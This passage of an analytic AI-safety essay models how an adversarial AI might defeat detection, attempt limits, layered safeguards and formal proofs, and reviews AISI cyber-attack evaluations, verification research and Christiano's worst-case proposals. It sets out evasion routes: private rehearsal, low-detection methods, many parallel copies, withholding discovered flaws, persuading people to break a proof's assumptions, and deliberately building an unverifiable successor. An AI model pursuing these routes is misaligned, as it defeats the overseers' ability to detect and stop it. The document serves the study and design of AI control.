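|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

Limiting the number of attempts matters a lot if detection is unlikely, but it does little if detection is likely, because the contest will then usually be over within about ten attempts anyway.

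Detection may also deter an adversary from trying. If it wins 1% of the time and gets caught otherwise, trying is worthwhile only if a win is worth more than 99 times what it would lose by getting caught. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor responds similarly to the saying that attackers need only one bug. He argues that defenders don't have to make a system invulnerable, and that they win when breaking in takes more resources than it is worth to the attacker. However, an AI system that expects its developers to replace it soon may have too little to lose to be deterred, though catching it would still stop it.

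The reassuring figure of 1% depends on several assumptions, and an adversary has reason to undermine all of them.

The adversary may be able to rehearse in private. A burglar who buys the same model of lock can practise at home, where failed attempts carry no risk. Wang and colleagues' attacker could likewise lose any number of practice games to a frozen copy of KataGo. If rehearsal reproduces the real defense perfectly, the adversary can search with *d* = 0 and make its first real attempt with a plan that works. Even imperfect rehearsal is dangerous. If it eliminates 99% of the plans that would lead to detection and none that would succeed, *d* falls by a factor of 100 relative to *s*, and the adversary's chance of success rises from 1% to 50%.

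The adversary can also choose the method with the highest ratio of *s* to *d*. Suppose nearly all methods have the values above, but one succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and leads to detection once in a million. An adversary that uses only this method wins 91% of the time. The overseers would probably not notice the problem in their statistics, because the average detection rate over all methods would still be close to 10%.

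This method takes about 91,000 attempts on average. A human burglar would give up, but Yao's example system, which makes 1,000 decisions a second, could make them in a minute and a half. A limit of 1,000 attempts would bring the chance of success back down to 1%. Limiting attempts therefore makes sense even when detection seems to work well, because the limit protects against the slow, inconspicuous methods that detection misses.

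The overseers may also not act on what they detect. They may have too many alarms to read or a deadline to meet, or they may think a harmless explanation is more likely. If they stop the system after only one detection in a hundred, the effective value of *d* is 0.001 and the adversary again wins half the time. The July agents wrote openly about their plans, but the attack on Hugging Face still went ahead.

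Stopping one copy of a system is not enough if others keep running. If 100 copies each make an independent attempt, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding before the overseers stop it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The overseers can keep that chance near 1% only if they stop every copy the first time they detect an attempt.

### Racing to find the same flaw

An attacker who looks for bugs in software on their own computer runs no risk of detection, so the defender's main protection is to find and fix the bugs first. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a simple calculation to show how hard this is.

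Anderson supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to stop him and can test for ten million hours a year, because he has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments.

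With *N* bugs, an average of *T* hours to find each one, and *a* and *b* hours of testing by the attacker and the defender, the model gives

$$\text{bugs the attacker finds}\approx \frac{N a}{T}, \qquad \Pr[\text{defender has found a given bug}] = 1-e^{-b/T}.$$

Paddy finds about one bug in the first year. Brian finds about 10,000, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 1%. (The 2001 paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from its own numbers. Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* has the correct figures.)

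The textbook then gives Brian 50,000 computer science graduates, which raises his total to 100 million hours a year. Anderson says that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years, though the chance under the model is only 63%. By then, Paddy would on average still know of three or four bugs that Brian had missed. Anderson adds that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would stop reading them, which is another case of people not acting on what they detect.

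The number of bugs Paddy finds depends on *N*, the number of bugs in the product, but Brian's chance of knowing a particular bug doesn't. So Brian should worry more about how many bugs there are than about finding Paddy's bug. If the product had only 100 bugs that were equally hard to find, Paddy would need 10,000 years to find one.

Anderson considers three ways an attacker could have fewer bugs to exploit. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so Paddy would need 100 helpers, or 100 years. A single change may remove many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that blocks a whole class of programming errors. Or engineers can make the security-critical part small enough to find all the bugs in it. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the textbook's second edition, describes simplicity as the key. It reports that the compiler fix for the best-known class of these errors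 had taken many years and was still incomplete.

### Whether flaws run out

Large programs seem to contain a great many flaws. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of finished commercial code. For the 35 million lines that Anderson assumes for Windows 2000, that is about 12,000 bugs, close to 1% of Anderson's figure of a million. A statistical study by Eric Rescorla, which the blog was discussing, also concluded that security bugs were very numerous.

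Testing may remove bugs slowly. According to Anderson's textbook, if a program had a single bug, the chance that it survived *t* tests would fall exponentially with *t*. But large programs have many bugs, some far harder to find than others, and the chance that the next test finds a bug tends to fall only in proportion to 1/*t*. Making such a program ten times as reliable takes about ten times as much testing in total.

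OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasize security, provides some evidence that flaws do run out. Ozment (2005) found signs of depletion in its code in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. A later analysis with more data found that depletion started later and was slower than he had first estimated, but his dissertation still reports that the rate of vulnerability discovery declined. This is encouraging for mature software that changes little, but new code brings new bugs, and AI developers replace their systems every few months.

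Engineers can plant bugs to estimate how many real ones remain. If a tester finds 70 of 100 planted bugs and 70 others, about 30 unplanted bugs probably remain. But Anderson warns that this estimate assumes the unknown bugs are as easy to find as the known ones, when they are almost always harder to find.

Attackers and defenders also tend to find the same bugs more often than Anderson's model implies. If a million bugs were equally hard to find and two people each found 100 of them, there would be only about a 1% chance that they had any in common. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 real vulnerabilities and found that two or more separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of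 just under 8%.

These figures suggest that some bugs are much easier to find than others, so a defender who fixes the obvious ones removes more of an attacker's options than the simple model implies. But the figures cover reported bugs, many of them reported for a reward and some found by Google's own automated testing. Bugs that attackers keep to themselves could be rediscovered at a different rate. Herr and colleagues mention five serious vulnerabilities leaked from the US National Security Agency, of which only one had already been found and used by someone else. They warn against reading much into so small a sample.

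RAND, a research organization, studied vulnerabilities that were not yet public. According to a press release quoted by Flashpoint, the chance of two people finding the same one was about 5.7% a year, and a vulnerability stayed private for 6.9 years on average. If the yearly chance is constant, somebody else finds about a third of them in 6.9 years. A third is much better for defenders than 1%, but it still leaves the attacker with most of the vulnerabilities.

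An adversary may find a flaw and still be unable to use it. An article in ;login: (2019) cites data on about 199,000 very serious vulnerabilities, of which only 5.8% had a known exploit or a demonstration that one was possible. Many of the rest may have been usable if somebody had tried, so a system that can write exploits easily could considerably raise the share that have one.

If attackers and defenders use the same AI model to look for flaws, they will probably find many of the same ones. This favours defenders who search first, because they can fix what the model finds before an attacker gets access. The advantage may disappear when the model doing the search is also the suspected adversary, because it could report most of the flaws and withhold some to exploit later.

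### Layers that fail together

Engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.01% of attacks get past both. But if both layers miss the same attacks, 1% still get through, the same as with one layer.

If two independent layers each miss 1% of attacks, together they miss 0.01%, and an adversary that knows the layers will choose one of the attacks that both miss. An adversary that has to try attacks at random needs 10,000 attempts on average, compared with 100 against a single layer. This is a large gain if every blocked attempt raises the alarm, because an adversary with only one attempt succeeds 0.01% of the time. An adversary that can test attacks on both layers in private will still succeed, but after a longer search.

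The gain from layering safeguards can also disappear if the adversary can defeat each layer separately. A lock with two dials of 100 positions has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks in the right position, a burglar needs at most 200 tries. Similarly, a safeguard that reveals which layer blocked an attack makes the next attack easier.

Two defensive layers that never miss the same attack protect better than two whose misses are independent. Even if each misses 1% of attacks, together they miss none, which is a worst-case guarantee. So whether a second layer catches what the first misses matters more than its average performance.

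Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a condition that defeats all ten makes the total risk at least ten million times the independent figure.

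Dung and Mai examine seven techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Bengio's Scientist AI. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human judgments in RLHF with judgments an AI system makes based on written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. Both fit into current training as easily as RLHF does.

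In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into parts for AI assistants and then trains the assistants on the combined results. Dung and Mai ask which of seven conditions might make each technique fail. The table lists the clear cases.

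| Condition | Techniques that may fail under it |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
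| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three gives much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but developers may not be willing to pay for them.

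The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Some of their classifications are shaky. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, although their discussion says it may be prone to both. Two techniques can also share a condition without failing in the same cases. A system that fakes good behaviour might fool human graders but leave traces that representation engineering detects. The table is more useful for showing where an adversary might look for an overlap than for estimating a probability.

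### How quickly the limits move

A safeguard that works because an adversary lacks some ability stops working if the adversary acquires it. AISI has measured one such ability with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability*, Mythos Preview's performance improved with more computing power, so these figures depended partly on how much AISI provided.

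In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. It also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that exercise before. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure precisely the improvement on The Last Ones, where the earlier version succeeded 3 times. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time.

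Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI then spent five months building a much harder test, called Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The new test has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

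Two models had solved the simulation by December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

The Astra models had an objective and no instructions on how to reach it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. A lack of prior knowledge about the defense didn't stop them, because they could learn about it during the attack. Computing power was not much of an obstacle either, since the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A company could spend the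 same amount to look for weaknesses in its own network, though it would have to repeat the search after every fix and whenever a better model appeared.

But getting caught had no consequences in this test. The network ran automated protection software, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them. In the model above, this means *d* = 0, so an adversary that can keep trying is certain to win if it has any chance at all. The results show that *s* had risen enough to make success routine within a day or two, but not how the models would do against defenders who could remove them from the network. The National Cyber Security Centre likewise said that the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

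Other conditions also made the test easier. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal services directly, without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to correct this in the next version. But AISI thinks larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could have improved the results.

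The abilities of the best models also tend to spread to models that anyone can download. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. The gap between downloadable models and the best models varies, though, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model. A person who runs a downloaded model privately can rehearse with it as often as they like, and its developer cannot notice or stop them.

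A developer can try to build in a safety margin and estimate how long it will last. AISI cites results implying that the length of the software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If a safeguard were secure only because defeating it required a task 1,000 times longer than current models can complete, that growth would use up the margin in about three and a half years. The estimate would be much too long if a new model could take a shortcut, and AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy shows how easily experts can misjudge how long a margin will last.

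### How people restrain one another

People with conflicting interests often keep each other in check fairly well without perfect guarantees or a deep understanding of the human mind. Banks, for example, cannot prove that their employees will never steal. They rely on audits, divided responsibilities and the threat of prison, and most of them survive. This counts against the claim that only worst-case guarantees are useful against an intelligent adversary.

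The limits in this section help explain why auditing employees works. A dishonest employee is usually about as clever as the auditors and has only a few chances before somebody becomes suspicious. The employee can't practise on a copy of the auditor, and getting caught can ruin their life. In the model, *s* is small, *d* is fairly large and attempts are few.

Developers could try to keep AI systems under similar limits. People would check the first systems, which could then help people check slightly more capable ones, and so on. This might work without anyone fully understanding how the systems think, provided that each generation is only a little more capable than its overseers and that the overseers don't collude with the systems they check. The first condition could easily fail. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

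People also often fail to protect themselves from one another, as frauds, burglaries and coups show. Societies tolerate these failures partly because most do limited damage and leave time to respond. On one reading of the security argument, a system needs the same kind of protection against human attackers as against superhuman ones, and failures against humans simply do much less damage. If so, the survival of most banks is weak evidence about an AI system that could do irreparable harm the first time it succeeded. The comparison is most convincing for AI systems of roughly human ability that get few attempts, and much less convincing for systems far more capable than the people and machines watching them.

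## What a worst-case guarantee covers and leaves open

Audits and detection only make an adversary's search for a failure less likely to succeed. A proof that no failure exists would make the search pointless, no matter how capable the adversary was or how many attempts it had. But a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

### When the assumptions may be false

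Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider scientific reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates only Pr[*X* | *A*], but the actual risk is

$$\Pr[X] = \Pr[X \mid A]\,\Pr[A] + \Pr[X \mid \neg A]\,\Pr[\neg A] .$$

Suppose the report gives a risk of one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed.

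A proof that the catastrophe is impossible rules it out only if the proof's assumptions hold. If they hold with a probability of 99%, there is a 1% chance that the proof doesn't apply to the real system. Even then, an accident may be unlikely. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand when the assumptions fail, the total risk is one in 100,000. But an adversary would look for a false assumption. If it found and used one in half the cases where the assumptions fail, the risk would be 0.5%, or 500 times as high.

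If a guarantee's assumptions have a 1% chance of being false, an adversary can't raise the risk of failure above 1%, because there are no failures to find when the assumptions are true. This limit disappears if the adversary can *make* an assumption false. For example, a proof that a program cannot reach the internet might assume that nobody connects its computer to a network, and a persuasive program could talk somebody into connecting it.

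Attackers have long looked for gaps in the assumptions behind encryption. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) recounts how Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring large numbers. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof was correct but didn't cover that attack. Other attackers have recovered secrets by measuring a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually leave out.

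Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2009, researchers broke a digital signature scheme whose designers had published a four-page security proof with an undetected error. For this reason, Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* applies the reasoning of Ord and colleagues to mathematics in general.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, and in the calculation. One of their examples is a safety analysis for a particle accelerator, which used about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of a particular catastrophe below two in a billion. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

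A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which largely removes errors of calculation. Yudkowsky, whom MIRI quotes, argued that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. But checking the proof doesn't show whether the model it relies on is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

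### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers, which agree by following rules, called protocols, that are notoriously hard to program correctly.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
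|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A user of Verdi could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in Chapar tested a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months of searching |

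The other specification bug was in IronFleet, which protects against carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't count the protection as part of the property they had proved. Users who relied on the proof for it would still have been wrong to do so.

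The hidden-command bug was one such gap. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check whether a user's text already contained them. Few ordinary users would type a request that looked like several commands, but an attacker could easily write one.

Hardware bugs can also break a proof's assumptions, though Fonseca and colleagues did not look for them. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that sometimes compute wrong answers without any warning, and reports a few such cores in every several thousand machines. A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, so it does not apply when the program runs on one of these cores.

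Still, the verified servers are good evidence for proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in them, though even mature unverified systems had many. The bugs they did find in the verified systems were mostly in connecting code, which is typically only a few hundred lines long in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Because the researchers knew where to look, they could build tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore remove a whole class of failures and leave much less to defend. However, three research prototypes are a small sample, and their developers could state what a server should do far more precisely than anyone can state what a safe AI system should do.

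### Three routes to worst-case performance

Christiano's 2018 proposal for AI requires much less than perfect behaviour. He wants a system that never produces an output that a capable overseer would judge catastrophic:

$$\text{for all } x \in S:\ \text{the overseer does not judge the output for } x \text{ catastrophic} .$$

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* requires acceptable behaviour in every case but good performance only on average. An assistant that manages a company's computers could be slow or often mistaken and still meet the worst-case requirement, as long as it never did something like copy itself to an outside server. Christiano limits the requirement further, to malign failures.

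The guarantee requires an overseer that can recognize any catastrophic output, so it doesn't cover outputs the overseer would miss. Christiano hopes that iterated amplification can produce an overseer much smarter than the system it judges. He discusses three ways to meet this requirement.

**Adversarial training** uses a second system to search for inputs that cause catastrophic outputs, then trains the first system on what the search finds. It stops working when the search can't find the remaining failures but they can still occur in real use. Christiano imagines that the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds to find. One computer would find about 25 failures in a year, and a million computers would find only about 45. The Go programs and Redwood's injury filter both had this problem, since new attacks kept succeeding after the systems were trained against the old ones.

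Developers can make the search for failures easier by letting the attacker change some of the system's internal activity directly, without finding an input that produces the change. But an attacker with too much freedom can make any system fail, and such a failure doesn't show that a real input could cause it.

**Verification** aims to prove that no input causes a catastrophic output. Checking every input would take far too long, so verifiers often prove something stronger that is easier to check. For example, suppose a toy network copies its input *x* into two neurons and outputs their difference, which is always 0. A simple verifier tracks only each neuron's range. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, so do both neurons, and the verifier computes an output range of −2 to 2 because it in effect lets an attacker set the two neurons separately.

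That is enough to prove the output never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1, although both are true. If the verifier divides the range of *x* into four equal pieces and checks each one, it can prove the output stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Dividing each of ten inputs this way would create about a million combinations to check. Proofs are therefore much easier when a system satisfies the property by a wide margin, and Christiano suggests training systems with this in mind.

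The other difficulty is the specification, because nobody can completely define a catastrophe. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification for a faster system. A reader objected that a verifier might have to consult this slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that it wouldn't need to if the property is easy to satisfy, but he doesn't consider any of his answers to the specification problem satisfactory on its own.

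**Transparency** means looking inside a system to see why it behaves as it does. Christiano imagines aliens who train captive humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always cooperate, so tests suggest they are reliable. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

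The aliens could then train the humans until such thoughts disappeared. But repeated training might remove only the thoughts that the aliens understood. Christiano therefore thinks that developers who aren't sure of their methods should treat a single such discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Transparency can reveal a danger, but it doesn't give a worst-case guarantee without a proof that the inspection would reveal every danger.

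Christiano wrote as an outsider to all three fields. He thought worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with current methods might be impossible, but he knew of no convincing reason why the three approaches together had to fail.

### What researchers could certify by 2026

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raised the possibility that worst-case robustness would keep lagging behind average-case capability. Formal verification does lag far behind. Its main competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven teams entered in 2026, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural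 network verification an open problem.

A typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of one particular image. The proof doesn't cover images beyond that distance. The networks range from small ones that help aircraft avoid collisions to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Each tool runs on a single rented machine, and the time limits for all the tasks in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which would allow 3.6 minutes per image for a benchmark of 100 images.

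Even these proofs depend on assumptions about the computer. Many verifiers model networks with exact numbers, but real networks run on rounded ones. The competition's earlier rules allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could in principle prove that no failure existed while another got credit for finding one. The organizers tightened the rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the boundary can still change from safe to unsafe depending on the details of the computation.

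*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) surveys guarantees for large language models and finds that they cover wrappers around the model, distributions of prompts, tests or records of behaviour, but not the model's own worst case. Erase-and-Check, for example, is a wrapper around a safety filter. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a harmful request to get it past the filter. The wrapper shows the filter the full prompt, then the prompt without its last word, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails whatever words the attacker chose. The guarantee covers the worst case over the added words, but only for requests that the filter would catch without them.

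*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that research on verifying transformers, the type of network behind these models, has focused on altered inputs rather than on the probability of rare failures. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates upper and lower limits on such a probability for models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, the program builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most likely unfinished one, and automatically checks each finished answer. If answers with a total probability of 90% have passed the check, 4% have failed and 6% are unfinished, the true failure rate is between 4% and 10%.

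These limits are certain if the check is correct, but they are better for proving danger than safety. Finding failing answers with a total probability of 4% proves a failure rate of at least 4%. To prove a rate below one in a million, the program would have to account for all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With the same budget, Wadhwa and colleagues certified risk for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a method based on random sampling.

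They also tested prompts drawn at random from a set of adversarial instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that set were risky for every model and task. This result is an average over prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes a new one.

### How hard verification has to be

Some writers argue that better tools can't close this gap, because verification is hard in principle. Großmann collects the main results. Checking even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network and EXPSPACE-complete for one idealized type of transformer. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and EXPSPACE-complete problems can require memory that grows exponentially with their size. For programs in general, checking is undecidable, which means no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

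Yao proves a similar theorem about safety by turning any logical formula into a policy that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. A fast method for verifying all policies would therefore also check all formulas quickly, and nobody has a method that does that. A formula with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 cases, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

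But particular formulas can be easy to check. If a controller opens a valve only when a certain switch is on, one line of logic proves that the valve stays shut whenever the switch is off, whatever the other 99 inputs are. Großmann acknowledges that the general results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". Those results count against a single procedure that could certify any AI system in any situation.

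Checking arbitrary programs is undecidable, but the developers of the verified servers proved important properties of programs with tens of thousands of lines because they wrote the programs and the proofs together. Yao lists limiting systems to what people can verify as one of three ways forward, though such systems may be less capable.

Yao says the difficulty remains when people tolerate a small error rate, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have. With *m* yes-or-no inputs and all combinations equally likely, that rate is 1 in 2^*m*. A tolerance of one in a billion is below it only if *m* is at most 29, and a computer can then try every combination, since there are at most 537 million. Yao claims that such a tolerance falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, but the opposite is true, because the region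 shrinks as *m* grows. An average-case guarantee is still not enough, because an adversary could look for the one combination in a billion that fails.

Hardness results matter more if the adversary can choose what people have to verify. Großmann cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but an AI system designing its successor might do so deliberately. A developer could respond by accepting only designs that come with a proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the developer could reject any design that was too hard to verify.

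### A threshold or a ranking

Nobody can be certain of a proof's assumptions, so if any remaining uncertainty made an assurance worthless against an adversary, proofs would be worthless too. Anyone who claims that only worst-case guarantees count therefore needs either to set a threshold for acceptable uncertainty or to rank assurances with proofs first.

If people set a threshold for acceptable risk, probabilistic safeguards can qualify as well. Suppose they accept a 1% chance that an adversary succeeds. A proof with a 99.5% chance of covering the real system passes. So does a random check of 21% of actions, if a harmful plan needs at least 20 bad actions and reviewers always recognize them and stop the plan. Neither passes if people accept only a one-in-a-billion chance. Independent arguments can help meet a strict threshold. Ord and colleagues describe a safety case for the Large Hadron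 Collider that gives three reasons not to fear black holes, each of which still applies if the previous ones fail. They say that the remaining uncertainty can be acceptable if it is low enough for the stakes.

Most supporters of proof think that proved systems are safer than unproved ones, not that proof makes safety certain. MIRI wrote that an advanced AI system might work if its makers proved it correct, but would definitely fail if they didn't. This allows that a proved system could fail, but it claims too much about unproved systems, which might have no objective that a failure would serve, or might be unable to find such a failure. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro says, more modestly, that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. He also says that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. But the theorem covers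 only statements that follow from the chosen axioms, and it doesn't guarantee a proof short enough to find.

These defenders' best reply is that a 1% doubt about a proof is different from a 1% failure rate. A better search helps an adversary find failures that exist, but it can't create them. A proof's advantage should therefore grow as AI systems become more capable, provided they can't make its assumptions false. Dalrymple (2023) relies on a similar idea in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a research thesis for the British government funder ARIA. He argues that testing won't be reliable enough if AI systems can exploit states of the world beyond human experience.

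Dalrymple wants proofs based on mathematical models of the world. Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate model is a strong assumption in a changing environment. A reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that proving software secure against attack is much easier than proving it harmless to everything else, because proving harmlessness would require specifying every kind of harm. The reply is therefore strongest for narrow properties, such as whether a program can send a command without a valid signature. For a claim as broad as "this system will never cause a catastrophe", the doubt about the model could be far more than 1%.
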